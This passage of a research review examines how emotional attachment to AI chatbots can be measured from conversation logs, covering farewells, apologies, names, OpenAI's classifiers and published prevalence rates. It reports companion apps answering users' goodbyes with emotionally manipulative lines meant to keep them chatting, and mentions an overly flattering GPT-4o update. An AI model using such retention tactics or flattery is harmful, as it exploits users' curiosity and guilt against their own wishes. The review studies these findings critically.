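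Counts from English don't transfer to other languages. Šekrst and Karlić point out that Japanese and Korean build levels of politeness into their grammar, and many European languages have a polite and a familiar word for "you". A yes-or-no label for politeness would mark nearly everybody as polite in some languages and miss important differences between speakers.

These studies show that "please" and "thank you" are uncommon in logs, vary with circumstances and have several ordinary causes. None of the studies also measured how attached the users were, so they don't show whether polite users are more attached than blunt ones.

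### Greetings and farewells

A goodbye looks like a more promising sign of emotional reliance, because nobody needs to say goodbye to a tool. A user who says good night to a chatbot is at least treating the conversation as a social event, and one who does so every night may be maintaining the closeness that attachment researchers look for.

De Freitas and colleagues counted farewells in three sets of conversations, using a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl":

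| Chatbot | Conversations | With a farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008 | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a wellbeing companion | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 companion in an earlier experiment | 2,198 | 11.8% |

Users of Cleverbot, a novelty that many people try for amusement, said goodbye twice as often as users of an app designed to support them. The users and the years differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but something other than attachment must explain the difference, which makes it harder to treat farewells as a sign of attachment.

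These figures are also shares of conversations, so it is hard to tell how many users say goodbye. In the experiment, 314 people talked to the companion daily for a week, averaging seven conversations each, and 259 conversations contained a farewell. If everyone had exactly seven conversations, those farewells could have come from 259 people (82% of participants) who each said goodbye once or from as few as 37 (12%) who did so every day, and only the daily goodbyes would look like a ritual.

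Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and at some of the longest lengths more than half did. De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that engaged users are more likely to say they are leaving. That may be so, but they searched every message, so longer conversations had more chances to produce a match, as they do with classifiers.

Farewells also have a practical use. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a review of older research, notes that first-time users expected chatbots to have opening and closing phrases, as people do. A closing "thank you" or "bye" could signal to a chatbot that the conversation was over. Owen's "good night" may only be his way of ending the conversation.

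Companion apps often don't let him. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular ones, sending 200 goodbyes to each after a short chat and recording the reply. Although their summary calls these "real farewells", GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chat and the goodbyes came from a prepared list. That hardly matters for a test of the apps, but it means the test has nothing to say about users. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

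| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, pleading, and writing as though the user could not leave without permission.

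The experiment with Jessie tested whether such lines keep people in the conversation. After an ordinary goodbye from Jessie, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported the more striking figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14-fold. Time spent rose only about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye.

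People stayed for reasons largely unrelated to fondness. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Three quarters of those whose replies the researchers read repeated that they were leaving. A researcher who saw only the logs would find longer sessions and more talk around the goodbye, and might interpret both as signs of attachment.

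Some farewells clearly show a bond. Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate was about to close, users had a few days' warning and a chance to say goodbye to their companions. The magazine presents such moments as the clearest evidence of how deep some of these connections go. Those goodbyes were informative because users knew they were final, whereas someone who types "bye" at the end of an ordinary night expects to return the next day.

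### Apologies

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, describes apologising as a way to repair and maintain relationships. By that logic, a user who apologises to an assistant believes there is something to repair.

Most written apologies aren't attempts to repair a relationship. "Sorry, I meant column B" corrects a mistake, and "I'm sorry to bother you" opens a request. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which compares the effects of polite prompts across languages, includes the second in a list of stock phrases, attached to a question about quantum entanglement. British users may apologize out of habit, even to objects.

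Schneider and colleagues found that the assistant made most of the apologies in the LMSYS conversations, typically because it was refusing a request. A program that counts "sorry" therefore has to separate the two speakers correctly, or it will count the assistant's apologies as the user's. Shao and colleagues' deferential category includes heavy hedging as well as excessive apology, so its 0.4% is not a rate of apologies.

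The experiment with Jessie is again the closest to a direct test. Its questions about guilt included whether participants had felt like apologising to the chatbot for trying to leave, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. De Freitas and colleagues had expected a brief chat with a stranger to produce little guilt, which people feel mostly towards those they are close to. The result therefore doesn't show what an apology means from someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Even that person could apologise out of moral regard for AI without feeling close to the companion, a possibility the AI Attachment Scale allows for.

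What a user apologises for is more informative than the word "sorry". An apology for a typo concerns the task, but a user who apologises for being away all week assumes that the assistant noticed, or that they owed it some time.

### Names and relationship titles

In Ainsworth's account, an affectional bond is with one particular figure, and naming something is a way of making it particular. People name some objects, such as boats and cars, but usually not others, such as staplers.

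Names are hard to interpret because companies have already named their products. A user who writes "Hi Claude" is using the name on the screen, and one who says "Alexa" needs the word to wake the device. Replika asks new users to name their companion, so having a name for it shows only that the user finished signing up. On a service such as Character.ai, the name comes with the character. Someone running several assistants at once may name them just to tell them apart.

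A name the user invented, for a product that did not prompt for one, is better evidence, and it is better still if the user objects to losing it. Suppose Owen calls his assistant Mags, then moves to a rival company's chatbot and calls that Mags too. The name may be only a label for whichever chatbot he is using. Or he may feel that the same Mags has moved with him, in which case his bond is with a character rather than a product. Only what he says about the move could show which is true.

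Pet names affect a message's tone but are weak evidence of emotional reliance, since words like "love" are ordinary politeness in some places. Sharma and colleagues chose not to count "buddy" as dependence when building their scale, but users who call an AI "buddy" may still be dependent on it.

A user who calls an AI "friend" or "boyfriend" goes further, by specifying what the relationship is supposed to be. These titles can also have sources other than emotional reliance. Replika has let users choose a relationship, such as friend, partner or mentor, so a user may just be repeating the app's label. Many other titles are part of fiction. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) found two main themes in companion chats shared on Reddit: playing characters, often from games and anime, and romantic or sexual talk. In such chats, "boyfriend" may describe a character's role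 in the story.

Shao and colleagues, Šekrst and Karlić, and Schneider and colleagues did not count names or titles separately, so their large samples provide no evidence about either. The argument that names and titles are signs of emotional reliance rests mostly on what they mean when people use them with each other, and on accounts from companion app users who would probably have described themselves as attached anyway.

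### "I missed you", "you understand me" and "we"

Relational verbs come closest to the content of the questionnaires. "I missed you" touches on two of Ainsworth's criteria, wanting to stay close and distress at separation. According to Harvard's summary of De Freitas's work, people show every sign of attachment with AI companions. Its evidence for closeness is a study of 14 Replika users, which is enough to show that such users exist but not how often "I missed you" comes from one of them.

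As a greeting, "I missed you" can mean very little. Colleagues say "we missed you" to someone back from a day's sick leave. It means more when the user adds details that a routine greeting wouldn't include, such as what the absence was like or what they did about it. A user who writes "I missed you, I kept opening the app while it was down" is reporting a behaviour, which is less likely to be mere politeness.

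Verbs of understanding depend even more on context. "You understand me" may express a feeling of finally being understood. "Do you understand?" after a page of instructions is a check, and "remember, no commas" is an order. If a dictionary counted "understand" and "remember" as relational, people who write careful prompts would score highest.

"We" might show that a user has started to think of themselves and the assistant as a pair. It might also refer to joint work, as in "can we fix this formula", which is how people talk to tradespeople too. Often it doesn't include the assistant, because the user is writing on behalf of a company or a family. Chu and colleagues found that users referred to themselves more in emotional messages than in the rest of the conversation. But that doesn't show that they said "we" more, since people can refer to themselves using only "I".

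### When the assistant sets the tone

Users may produce any of these markers in response to something the assistant wrote. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed 395 outputs that people had described as human-like or harmful. They identified 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, including claims to feelings and vulnerability. Several of their examples came from Replika, including "You can't ignore me forever!" A user who answers "I wasn't ignoring you, I was at work" has used a relational verb and excused an absence, but the app used the verb and raised the absence first.

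Chu and colleagues studied how emotion passes between users and chatbots. They gathered 39,554 conversations from screenshots posted to Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and kept the 17,822 in which at least one of the user's messages scored high for an emotion such as love, anger or sadness. They compared each user message with the chatbot's next reply. The chatbots tended to answer with the same emotion, and across whole conversations they expressed more love and optimism than the users did. The average differences were small but consistent. The chatbots' most distinctive words included stage directions such as "smiles", "laughs" and "nods".

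A user who writes something fond is likely to get something at least as fond back. If the user then answers in kind, affectionate messages will pile up, and a count of them will partly reflect how the chatbot replies. Chu and colleagues tested only whether chatbots follow users, not whether users follow chatbots. They found that the chatbots copied users' emotion but not their writing style.

Chu and colleagues say their sample is far from typical. People post screenshots that are funny, shocking or touching, and the researchers then selected the emotional ones. The software that turned the screenshots into text was about 90% accurate in a check that included whether it attributed messages to the right speaker. Attribution errors matter when the question is who said "I love you".

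The experiment with Jessie is better evidence for the other half of the loop, the chatbot's effect on how people write, because participants were randomly assigned the line they saw. Among those who wrote back, 55% were polite after being told that they were leaving too soon, compared with 22% after the "one more thing" line. Everyone who wrote back to the "one more thing" line was curious, compared with 2% of those who wrote back to a plea not to be abandoned. The lines also affected who wrote back, so these percentages don't measure each line's effect exactly, but they do show that one sentence from a chatbot can change the tone of what people type to it.

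Comparisons between products are risky because users may be repeating an app's wording. If users of one app write "I missed you" twice as often as users of another, they may be more attached, or their app may use the phrase first. A researcher could separate these explanations by counting a phrase only when the user introduces it, but this would miss people who repeat the phrase and mean it.

### Coding eight messages

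The eight invented messages below all contain a word or phrase that a simple search for markers would find. A coder who can see the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier conversations would treat the messages very differently.

| | Message | Who is addressed | Role-play? | Job in the task | Recurs? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sorry, I meant column B" | The assistant | No | Corrects an instruction | No | Not relational |
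| 2 | "Sorry I haven't talked to you all week" | The assistant | No | None | Third time in two months | Relational |
| 3 | "'I missed you,' she said, and dropped her suitcase" | A character in a story | Fiction | Is part of the story | No | Not relational |
| 4 | "Dear Claude, you've been my best friend since school" | A human friend named Claude | No | Is a letter to proofread | No | Not relational |
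| 5 | "Good morning! Can you check this formula?" | The assistant | No | Opens a request | Daily, from the first day | Habit |
| 6 | "Thanks, bye" | The assistant | No | Ends the session | Most sessions | Habit |
| 7 | "Should we tell the landlord before Friday?" | The assistant, but "we" is the user and her husband | No | Asks for advice | No | Not relational |
| 8 | "You're my boyfriend, you should notice when I'm sad" | A companion character | Perhaps | None | Most weeks | Unclear |

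It makes sense to check first whether the words are addressed to the assistant, because if they aren't, nothing else about them matters. This check rules out messages 3 and 4. The letter is the harder of the two for a program to rule out, because it contains the assistant's name, the word "you" and a declaration of friendship. The only clue that it isn't for the assistant is the user's request to proofread it, which may have come several messages earlier. Message 7 needs a related check, because the user is asking the assistant a question but "we" doesn't include the assistant.

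It also matters whether the words serve a task. Message 1 depends on the spreadsheet, and its correction would be the same without the apology. Messages 5 and 6 open and close a piece of work. The main reason to take Message 2 seriously as a possible sign of emotional reliance is that it serves no task. The user gains nothing by sending it, unless they believe it will improve the answers.

A strict rule would do the most harm with role-play, because excluding all of it would remove many of the users that a study of attachment most needs. Nguyen and colleagues exclude obvious role-play, which is sensible for a user writing a detective story. But Scientific American describes chatting with a companion as a kind of role-play that the person and the computer carry on together, and some of these people grieve when it ends. Message 8 therefore gets its own code. A coder could change it to "relational"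 if the user stepped outside the story, for example by writing that she had told her sister about him.

Recurrence comes last because repetition strengthens a marker only if the marker already meant something. A user who makes a hundred corrections, for example, is still only correcting. Repetition alone also doesn't distinguish a bond from a habit. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which draws on about 140,000 conversations from about 8,000 users, found that people's ways of writing to a chatbot settle as they gain experience. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found that users' habits tend to persist, and cites related work in which their patterns of expression formed within the first three to five conversations. Someone who has said good morning every day from the start probably already had the habit, but if the greeting first appears in the fifth month, the change needs explaining.

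A word search would have flagged all eight messages. Its precision would be 12.5% if message 2 is the only real case, and 25% if message 8 is one too. These messages were made up to be difficult, so neither figure is an estimate of the search's precision on real conversations.

Even message 2, in which the user apologises for a week's silence, does not prove attachment, since moral regard for the AI or a running joke could also explain it. Finding out which would take a questionnaire, or at least a longer record of the same person. Public collections don't reliably provide such a record. Researchers who follow individuals through WildChat, a large public set of chatbot conversations, identify them by scrambled internet addresses, so two people sharing a connection may look like one user who is sometimes brisk and sometimes affectionate.

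## What have large studies of real conversations found?

AI companies can follow individuals far more reliably than outside researchers can, because they know which account sent each message. They can also survey the same people. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies. Phang and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations and surveyed some of its users. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025).

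The platform data come from late 2024, so the results describe an older version of ChatGPT with fewer users. OpenAI has since changed the model behind it, and ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users by February 2025 and more than 800 million by October 2025.

### What the classifiers look for

The tool behind both studies, EmoClassifiersV1, is a set of 25 prompts for a language model. Five are the broad screens described earlier, such as loneliness and potential dependence. The other 20 are specific: twelve judge the user's messages, six judge the assistant's, and two judge an exchange between them. Several come close to the markers discussed above:

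| Classifier | Whose words | What the prompt looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate Language | User | Affection or appreciation, as in "Thank you for being here" |
| Eagerness for Future Interactions | User | "Can't wait to talk to you again tomorrow" |
| Trust in Support | User | "I can always rely on you" or "You understand me" |
| Prefer Chatbot | User | "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" |
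| Distress from Unavailability | User | Frustration or anxiety when the chatbot is down, slow or unhelpful |
| Pet Name | Assistant | Words such as "honey" or "sweetie" |
| Relationship Title | Both | Asking for or accepting a title such as "girlfriend" |

None of the twelve user classifiers asks about names, greetings or apologies, so the study provides no evidence about those markers.

The prompts also differ in how strong the evidence must be for a conversation to count. Users rarely say they prefer a chatbot to their friends unless they mean it. But the distress prompt includes frustration at the chatbot "failing to serve the user's purpose", which Ruth might express after the third wrong formula. Her conversation would have to pass a broad screen before the distress prompt was applied. This screening prevents some false alarms but lowers recall. If the screen catches 80% of relevant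 conversations and the specific classifier catches 80% of those, the two together find only 64%.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as a description of overall user behavior and do not expect high precision for any single conversation. They later wrote EmoClassifiersV2, a larger set of 53 classifiers with clearer criteria and a validation set for each. Some of its prompts have several wordings, so researchers can check whether rephrasing a prompt changes the label. EmoClassifiersV2 has no screening stage and takes far more computation, and the team ran it only on the trial.

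The correction for long conversations introduced earlier gives a score of 0.10 to a conversation with one positive message in 100, and 0.42 to one with five. But it cannot distinguish a false alarm from a rare but sincere remark. If Owen admits in only one of 100 messages that he panicked during an outage, his conversation also scores 0.10.

When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to the trial, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Their main results don't include the correction. It would not have worked on the platform data, because there the model judged each whole conversation in a single query and did not count positive messages. Longer conversations may still have scored higher because they contained more for the model to find.

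### Voice users and heavy users

A preliminary run covered 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. They fired slightly more often with the older voice mode, which transcribed speech and read out a written reply, than with Advanced Voice Mode, which processes sound directly. People choose whether to talk or type, and someone who wants company may choose to talk, so these differences don't show that talking aloud makes people more emotional.

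The main analysis made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which summarizes both studies, mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably means classifications.) It compared two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Heavy users had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The controls were a random sample of voice users, so they do not represent the much larger group of users who only typed.

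Heavy users triggered every classifier more often on average. Phang and colleagues highlight three for which the rate could be more than double: pet names, expressions of desire, and demands on the user. All three classify ChatGPT's messages, so the results show that heavy users received more affectionate or needy replies, but not whether users or ChatGPT introduced that tone.

Rates vary so much between users that an average describes few of them well. For about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier, then ranked people by that share. On most classifiers, most people scored close to zero, often under 1% of their conversations. Among the tenth of users with the highest shares, the classifiers were triggered regularly, and for a few people they were triggered in more than half of their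 conversations.

The result shows that each kind of language comes disproportionately from a few people, even among heavy users. It doesn't establish a single group of emotionally reliant users, because users were ranked separately for each classifier. The tenth who were most affectionate may not be the same people as the tenth who were most distressed by outages.

Users who had written custom instructions for ChatGPT triggered the classifiers at about the same rates as users who had not. Custom instructions can give the assistant a personality, but many of these users had presumably asked only for shorter answers or better code.

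Phang and colleagues also looked for change over time among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, about half the group. They fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of positive conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, which is some evidence that heavy use does not usually become more emotional. This evidence is limited because the researchers began following people on an exceptionally busy day, and some decline after such a day is to be expected. Where emotional language did increase, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged it or something had happened in the user's life, such as a divorce.

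### Do people who sound attached call ChatGPT a friend?

In mid-November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed both groups through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. A minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, with heavy users slightly more likely to. Heavy users also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed.

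The most important test compared survey answers with conversations for about 400 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Those who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the broad classifiers more often than the others. They also showed more affection, credited ChatGPT with more human qualities and sought more support from it. Emotional language was also more common among users who expected to be upset by changes to the model, and that expectation is closer to Ainsworth's criteria than friendship is.

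Few studies have compared real messages with what the same people say about themselves. Here the two agree in the expected direction, which is evidence of convergent validity. But part of the agreement comes from the wording of the prompts. The affection prompt gives "You're a great friend" as an example, and the loneliness prompt lists calling the chatbot a friend as a sign of loneliness. Someone who calls ChatGPT a friend in conversation will probably also call it one in a survey, whether or not either statement reflects emotional reliance.

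The respondents had also chosen to answer, and people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more willing to take part. Respondents had to use the website to see the pop-up, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

The comparison also does not separate friendship from amount of use or loneliness. In addition, two groups can have different averages and still overlap a great deal. Many people who consider ChatGPT a friend may never say anything affectionate to it, while others who sound affectionate may consider it a tool. The comparison supports using the classifiers to describe groups, but it does not show that they can identify individuals.

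### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, because a survey of existing users cannot show what caused their feelings. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The experiment crossed three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation, making nine conditions. One version used only text. The other two used voice, with instructions that made one expressive and warm and the other formal and reserved. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything.

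Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot (an adapted ADS-9) and problematic use. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season caused either change.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, though one averaged almost 28. Those who used it longer tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, to report more problematic use, and to socialise less. The researchers assigned the chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how much extra time to spend, so people who were already getting lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT for longer.

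For socialising, we can partly compare the two directions. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.09 between how much people socialised beforehand and how long they used ChatGPT, so people who socialised less used it a little more. The correlation between length of use and change in socialising was −0.22. Squaring this shows that the two share about 5% of their variation, so length of use is related to the change in socialising but predicts it poorly.

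The effects of voice are difficult to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups scored lower on emotional dependence than the text group, with coefficients of −0.07 for the reserved voice and −0.11 for the warm one on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with longer daily use. The adjustment also weakens the experiment, because the chatbot version affected how long people used it: 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for the reserved voice and 6.2 for the warm one. Random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike when the comparison is between people who spent equal time.

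Participants assigned personal topics triggered the emotional classifiers more often than the others, as expected, since researchers had asked them to discuss treasured memories. Yet, adjusted for time, they scored lower on questionnaire measures of emotional dependence and problematic use than participants who could talk about anything. Among people who talked for longer, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Counting emotional language would therefore have ranked the personal-topic group as the most reliant, contrary to the questionnaire results.

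The researchers chose the topics, and someone who raises painful memories unprompted may differ from someone assigned to discuss them. The result still shows that a product or a study can increase emotional language without increasing dependence.

### A warmer voice, the same users

The chatbot used more emotional language with the warm voice than with the reserved one, but the people talking to it did not clearly use more. This bears on the concern that users merely echo the assistant's tone, and it seems to conflict with the experiment with Jessie, in which one sentence changed how people replied.

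In one experiment, Jessie made a pointed remark as people were leaving, while the other changed the chatbot's general manner over a month of mostly short conversations. People may answer a direct appeal even if a generally warm manner has little effect on them. The month-long trial also had limited power to detect changes in the small minority of people who often use emotional language.

On the platform, voice conversations were several times more likely than text conversations to trigger the classifiers. That difference disappeared in the trial, where people were randomly assigned to voice or text, and there was no clear sign that voice made them more emotional. According to OpenAI's summary, text users in the trial used more emotional language per message than voice users. The most likely explanation for the platform result is that people looking for emotional conversation chose voice.

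Participants who began the trial lonelier used more emotional language during it, and those who began with more social contact used less. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for people who began with more emotional dependence or problematic use. This suggests that the classifiers respond to loneliness instead of dependence, which would make them poor markers of dependence. But participants had little dependence to detect. They averaged 1.45 on the five-point dependence scale after the first week, and their average for problematic use was even lower. A study of people who already struggle to stop using AI might find a stronger relationship.

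### How common is emotional use?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The definition is meant to separate healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment that damages real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. What OpenAI calls "attachment" here is close to emotional overreliance.

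Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied OpenAI's published rate of 0.15% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. The multiplication is right, but it makes an uncertain estimate look like an actual count. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events. If its system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, false alarms alone would come to 0.1%, two-thirds of the published rate. Missed cases would instead make the published rate too low.

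The two percentages together give a rough idea of how often flagged users send concerning messages. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages must be flagged to produce a rate of 0.03%. If they send five times as many, the share falls to about 4%. Either way, a reviewer who read one of their messages at random would probably see no sign of a problem.

A broader definition gives a much higher rate for the same product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9% of messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, as reported in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia et al., 2026). Asking how to comfort a grieving colleague would presumably count, though it need not involve emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

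Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", a category that covers coaching, counselling, companionship, relationship advice, and romantic or sexual role-play. The sample was 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions. Before counting, Anthropic removed conversations about writing stories and other content, as well as role-play with fewer than four user messages.

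Most of the 2.9% was advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Some conversations in the counselling category involved professionals writing clinical documents. However, Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, so a person's reason for starting a chat may be a poor predictor of what it becomes.

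The rates also partly reflect the product, since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and people who want it have reason to go elsewhere. The study did not follow individual users, so its 2.9% does not measure how many people were involved. It also did not examine emotional dependence.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a newer figure that is about twice the earlier one, but it measures something different. The study began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. More than half of those conversations were about health or careers, and only 12% were about relationships, which is about 0.7% of the filtered sample. The 6% includes people asking whether to accept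 a job, but it might not include Owen telling Claude about his day.

Filtering for unique users also changes what the percentage means, because someone who talks to Claude fifty times a month has far less weight than in a sample of all conversations. That is sensible for learning what most people ask about, but heavy users matter most to a study of emotional reliance.

### What Reddit users post about

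Company data on emotional use are scarce, so Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder found recurring features in the posts, and a language model described the features and identified which posts showed them.

Two features were central to emotional use: therapy or emotional support, which appeared in 2,253 posts, and feelings of attachment or companionship, which appeared in 2,926. Together they account for 3.5% of the total. Only 364 posts had both. This supports the distinction between emotional reliance and attachment, since most people who write about being comforted by ChatGPT don't write about a bond with it.

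Naming the assistant came up in 3.6% of posts about companionship alone, compared with 0.4% of those about therapy alone and 0.8% of all posts. This is some of the best available evidence that naming an assistant goes with feeling attached to it. As a marker, though, naming would miss nearly everyone, because more than 96% of the companionship posts did not discuss a name. The people who wrote them may have named ChatGPT without mentioning it, but a post about one's relationship with a chatbot is a likely place for the name to come up. Companionship posts were also more likely than therapy posts to complain that the model had recently got worse, at 6.6% against 1.0%.

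Posts about therapy and companionship began to increase around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. To find turning points, Dai and colleagues fitted a line to each feature's frequency that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept only the bends that appeared in at least half. The method can link changes only to releases, and OpenAI had introduced a memory feature just weeks before GPT-4o, so the researchers make no formal claim that GPT-4o caused the increase.

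More posts also don't necessarily mean more use, because people post about what seems new or moving. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT to write code had become too ordinary to mention. Emotional use could have become more common, more intense or just more acceptable to talk about.

Dai and colleagues also asked whether someone monitoring the forum could have spotted the trend at the time. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, learns features from past posts and relearns them when they no longer describe new posts well. It tests whether a chosen feature has risen more than 5% above its historical level, while limiting the chance of a false alert to 10% however long the test runs. For the therapy feature, it would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour did not become a major public issue until April 2025, when OpenAI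 withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering.

The early alert depended on good features, and the test would never have raised an alert with those learned from the forum's first 16 weeks. The researchers also chose to monitor therapy after they knew it had become important. An alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, but they doubt that anyone would then have thought gratitude worth monitoring.

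When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users of the forum wrote 1,332 posts between 7 and 14 August complaining about GPT-5, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least 406 of these posts (30.5%). They contrast this with the small share of ChatGPT messages about emotional matters, and see the difference as evidence of how much emotional use affects people.

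The contrast depends partly on a broad definition. Only 164 of the complaints, or 12%, carried the original labels for therapy or companionship. The other 242 came from narrower groups of posts about grief, companion-like relationships or limits on the model's emotional behaviour. Someone could object to those limits on principle without having a bond with ChatGPT.

A share of complaints also doesn't show how many users are attached, because people complain about losing things they care about. If 2% of users were emotionally engaged with GPT-4o and wrote 30% of the complaints, they would be about 21 times as likely to complain as everyone else. Emotional engagement can therefore be common in complaints even if it is rare among users, so the 30.5% is better evidence of how strongly some people felt than of how many felt that way.

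### Why the rates differ

The published rates range from 0.03% to more than 30%:

| Source | What it counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment | ChatGPT messages | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and role-play | Claude conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Companionship, social and emotional issues | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% |
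| Anthropic, 2025 | All affective conversations | Claude conversations | 2.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | Therapy or companionship | Posts on r/ChatGPT | 3.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% |
| Dai and colleagues | Emotional engagement | Reddit complaints about GPT-5 | At least 30.5% |

Much of this spread comes from where each study sets its threshold. Chatterji and colleagues' 1.9% and OpenAI's 0.03% are both shares of ChatGPT messages, yet the first is more than 60 times the second. Chatterji and colleagues count messages on a subject, whereas OpenAI counts messages with signs of a possible problem. In Anthropic's 2025 sample, counting only romantic or sexual role-play, rather than all affective conversations, reduces the rate at least 29-fold.

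Counting users instead of messages has a smaller but still considerable effect, making OpenAI's rate five times as high. Counting users over a longer period could raise the rate further. Over a year, it would be far above the weekly 0.15% if different people qualified each week, but would hardly change if the same people did.

The findings also depend on who was studied, most obviously for the complaints about GPT-5, which came from people upset enough to write about it. The heavy voice users in the platform study are also unusual, so their results can't be generalized to everyone who uses ChatGPT. The low rates across all users also don't show that emotional language is rare among heavy users.

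Owen could appear in some of these figures and not others, even though his relationship with the assistant would be the same in every case. His nightly conversations might count as affective in Anthropic's 2025 study, but they would count as personal guidance only if he asked what to do. OpenAI might flag him if he mentioned that he had stopped calling his friends, and he would enter the Reddit data only if he posted there.

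These differences allow for measurement error, especially where a language model does the labelling. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model will name a problem in every conversation if the prompt doesn't let it answer that there is none. The resulting figures overstate how often problems occur and how serious they are. EmoClassifiersV1 avoids the most basic form of this mistake by allowing "no" and "unsure", but a prompt that sets a low threshold can still inflate a rate.

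All the rates based on ChatGPT and Claude usage data also come from the companies that make them, using definitions the companies chose. Outside researchers have only begun to get access to this data. In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups received only totals and summaries, and each sample covered a single period in April and May, so they could not tell whether any particular person was becoming more reliant.

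## Do people's word patterns match what they report about themselves?

Outside researchers can follow individual users who share their records. ChatGPT lets people download everything they have typed to it, and some agree to give researchers the file, known as a donated history. If the same people also fill in a questionnaire, researchers can check whether those who write in a certain way also report feeling a certain way.

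Three research teams have recently compared the language of ChatGPT or Character.AI users with their questionnaire answers. Each found some match, but none tested language against a scale of attachment to the AI.

### Anxiety about partners and emotional words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, looked for signs of attachment style in messages to ChatGPT. They used Prolific to recruit 510 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Only 168 completed both parts of the survey, and 105 of the donated chat histories were long enough and mostly in English.

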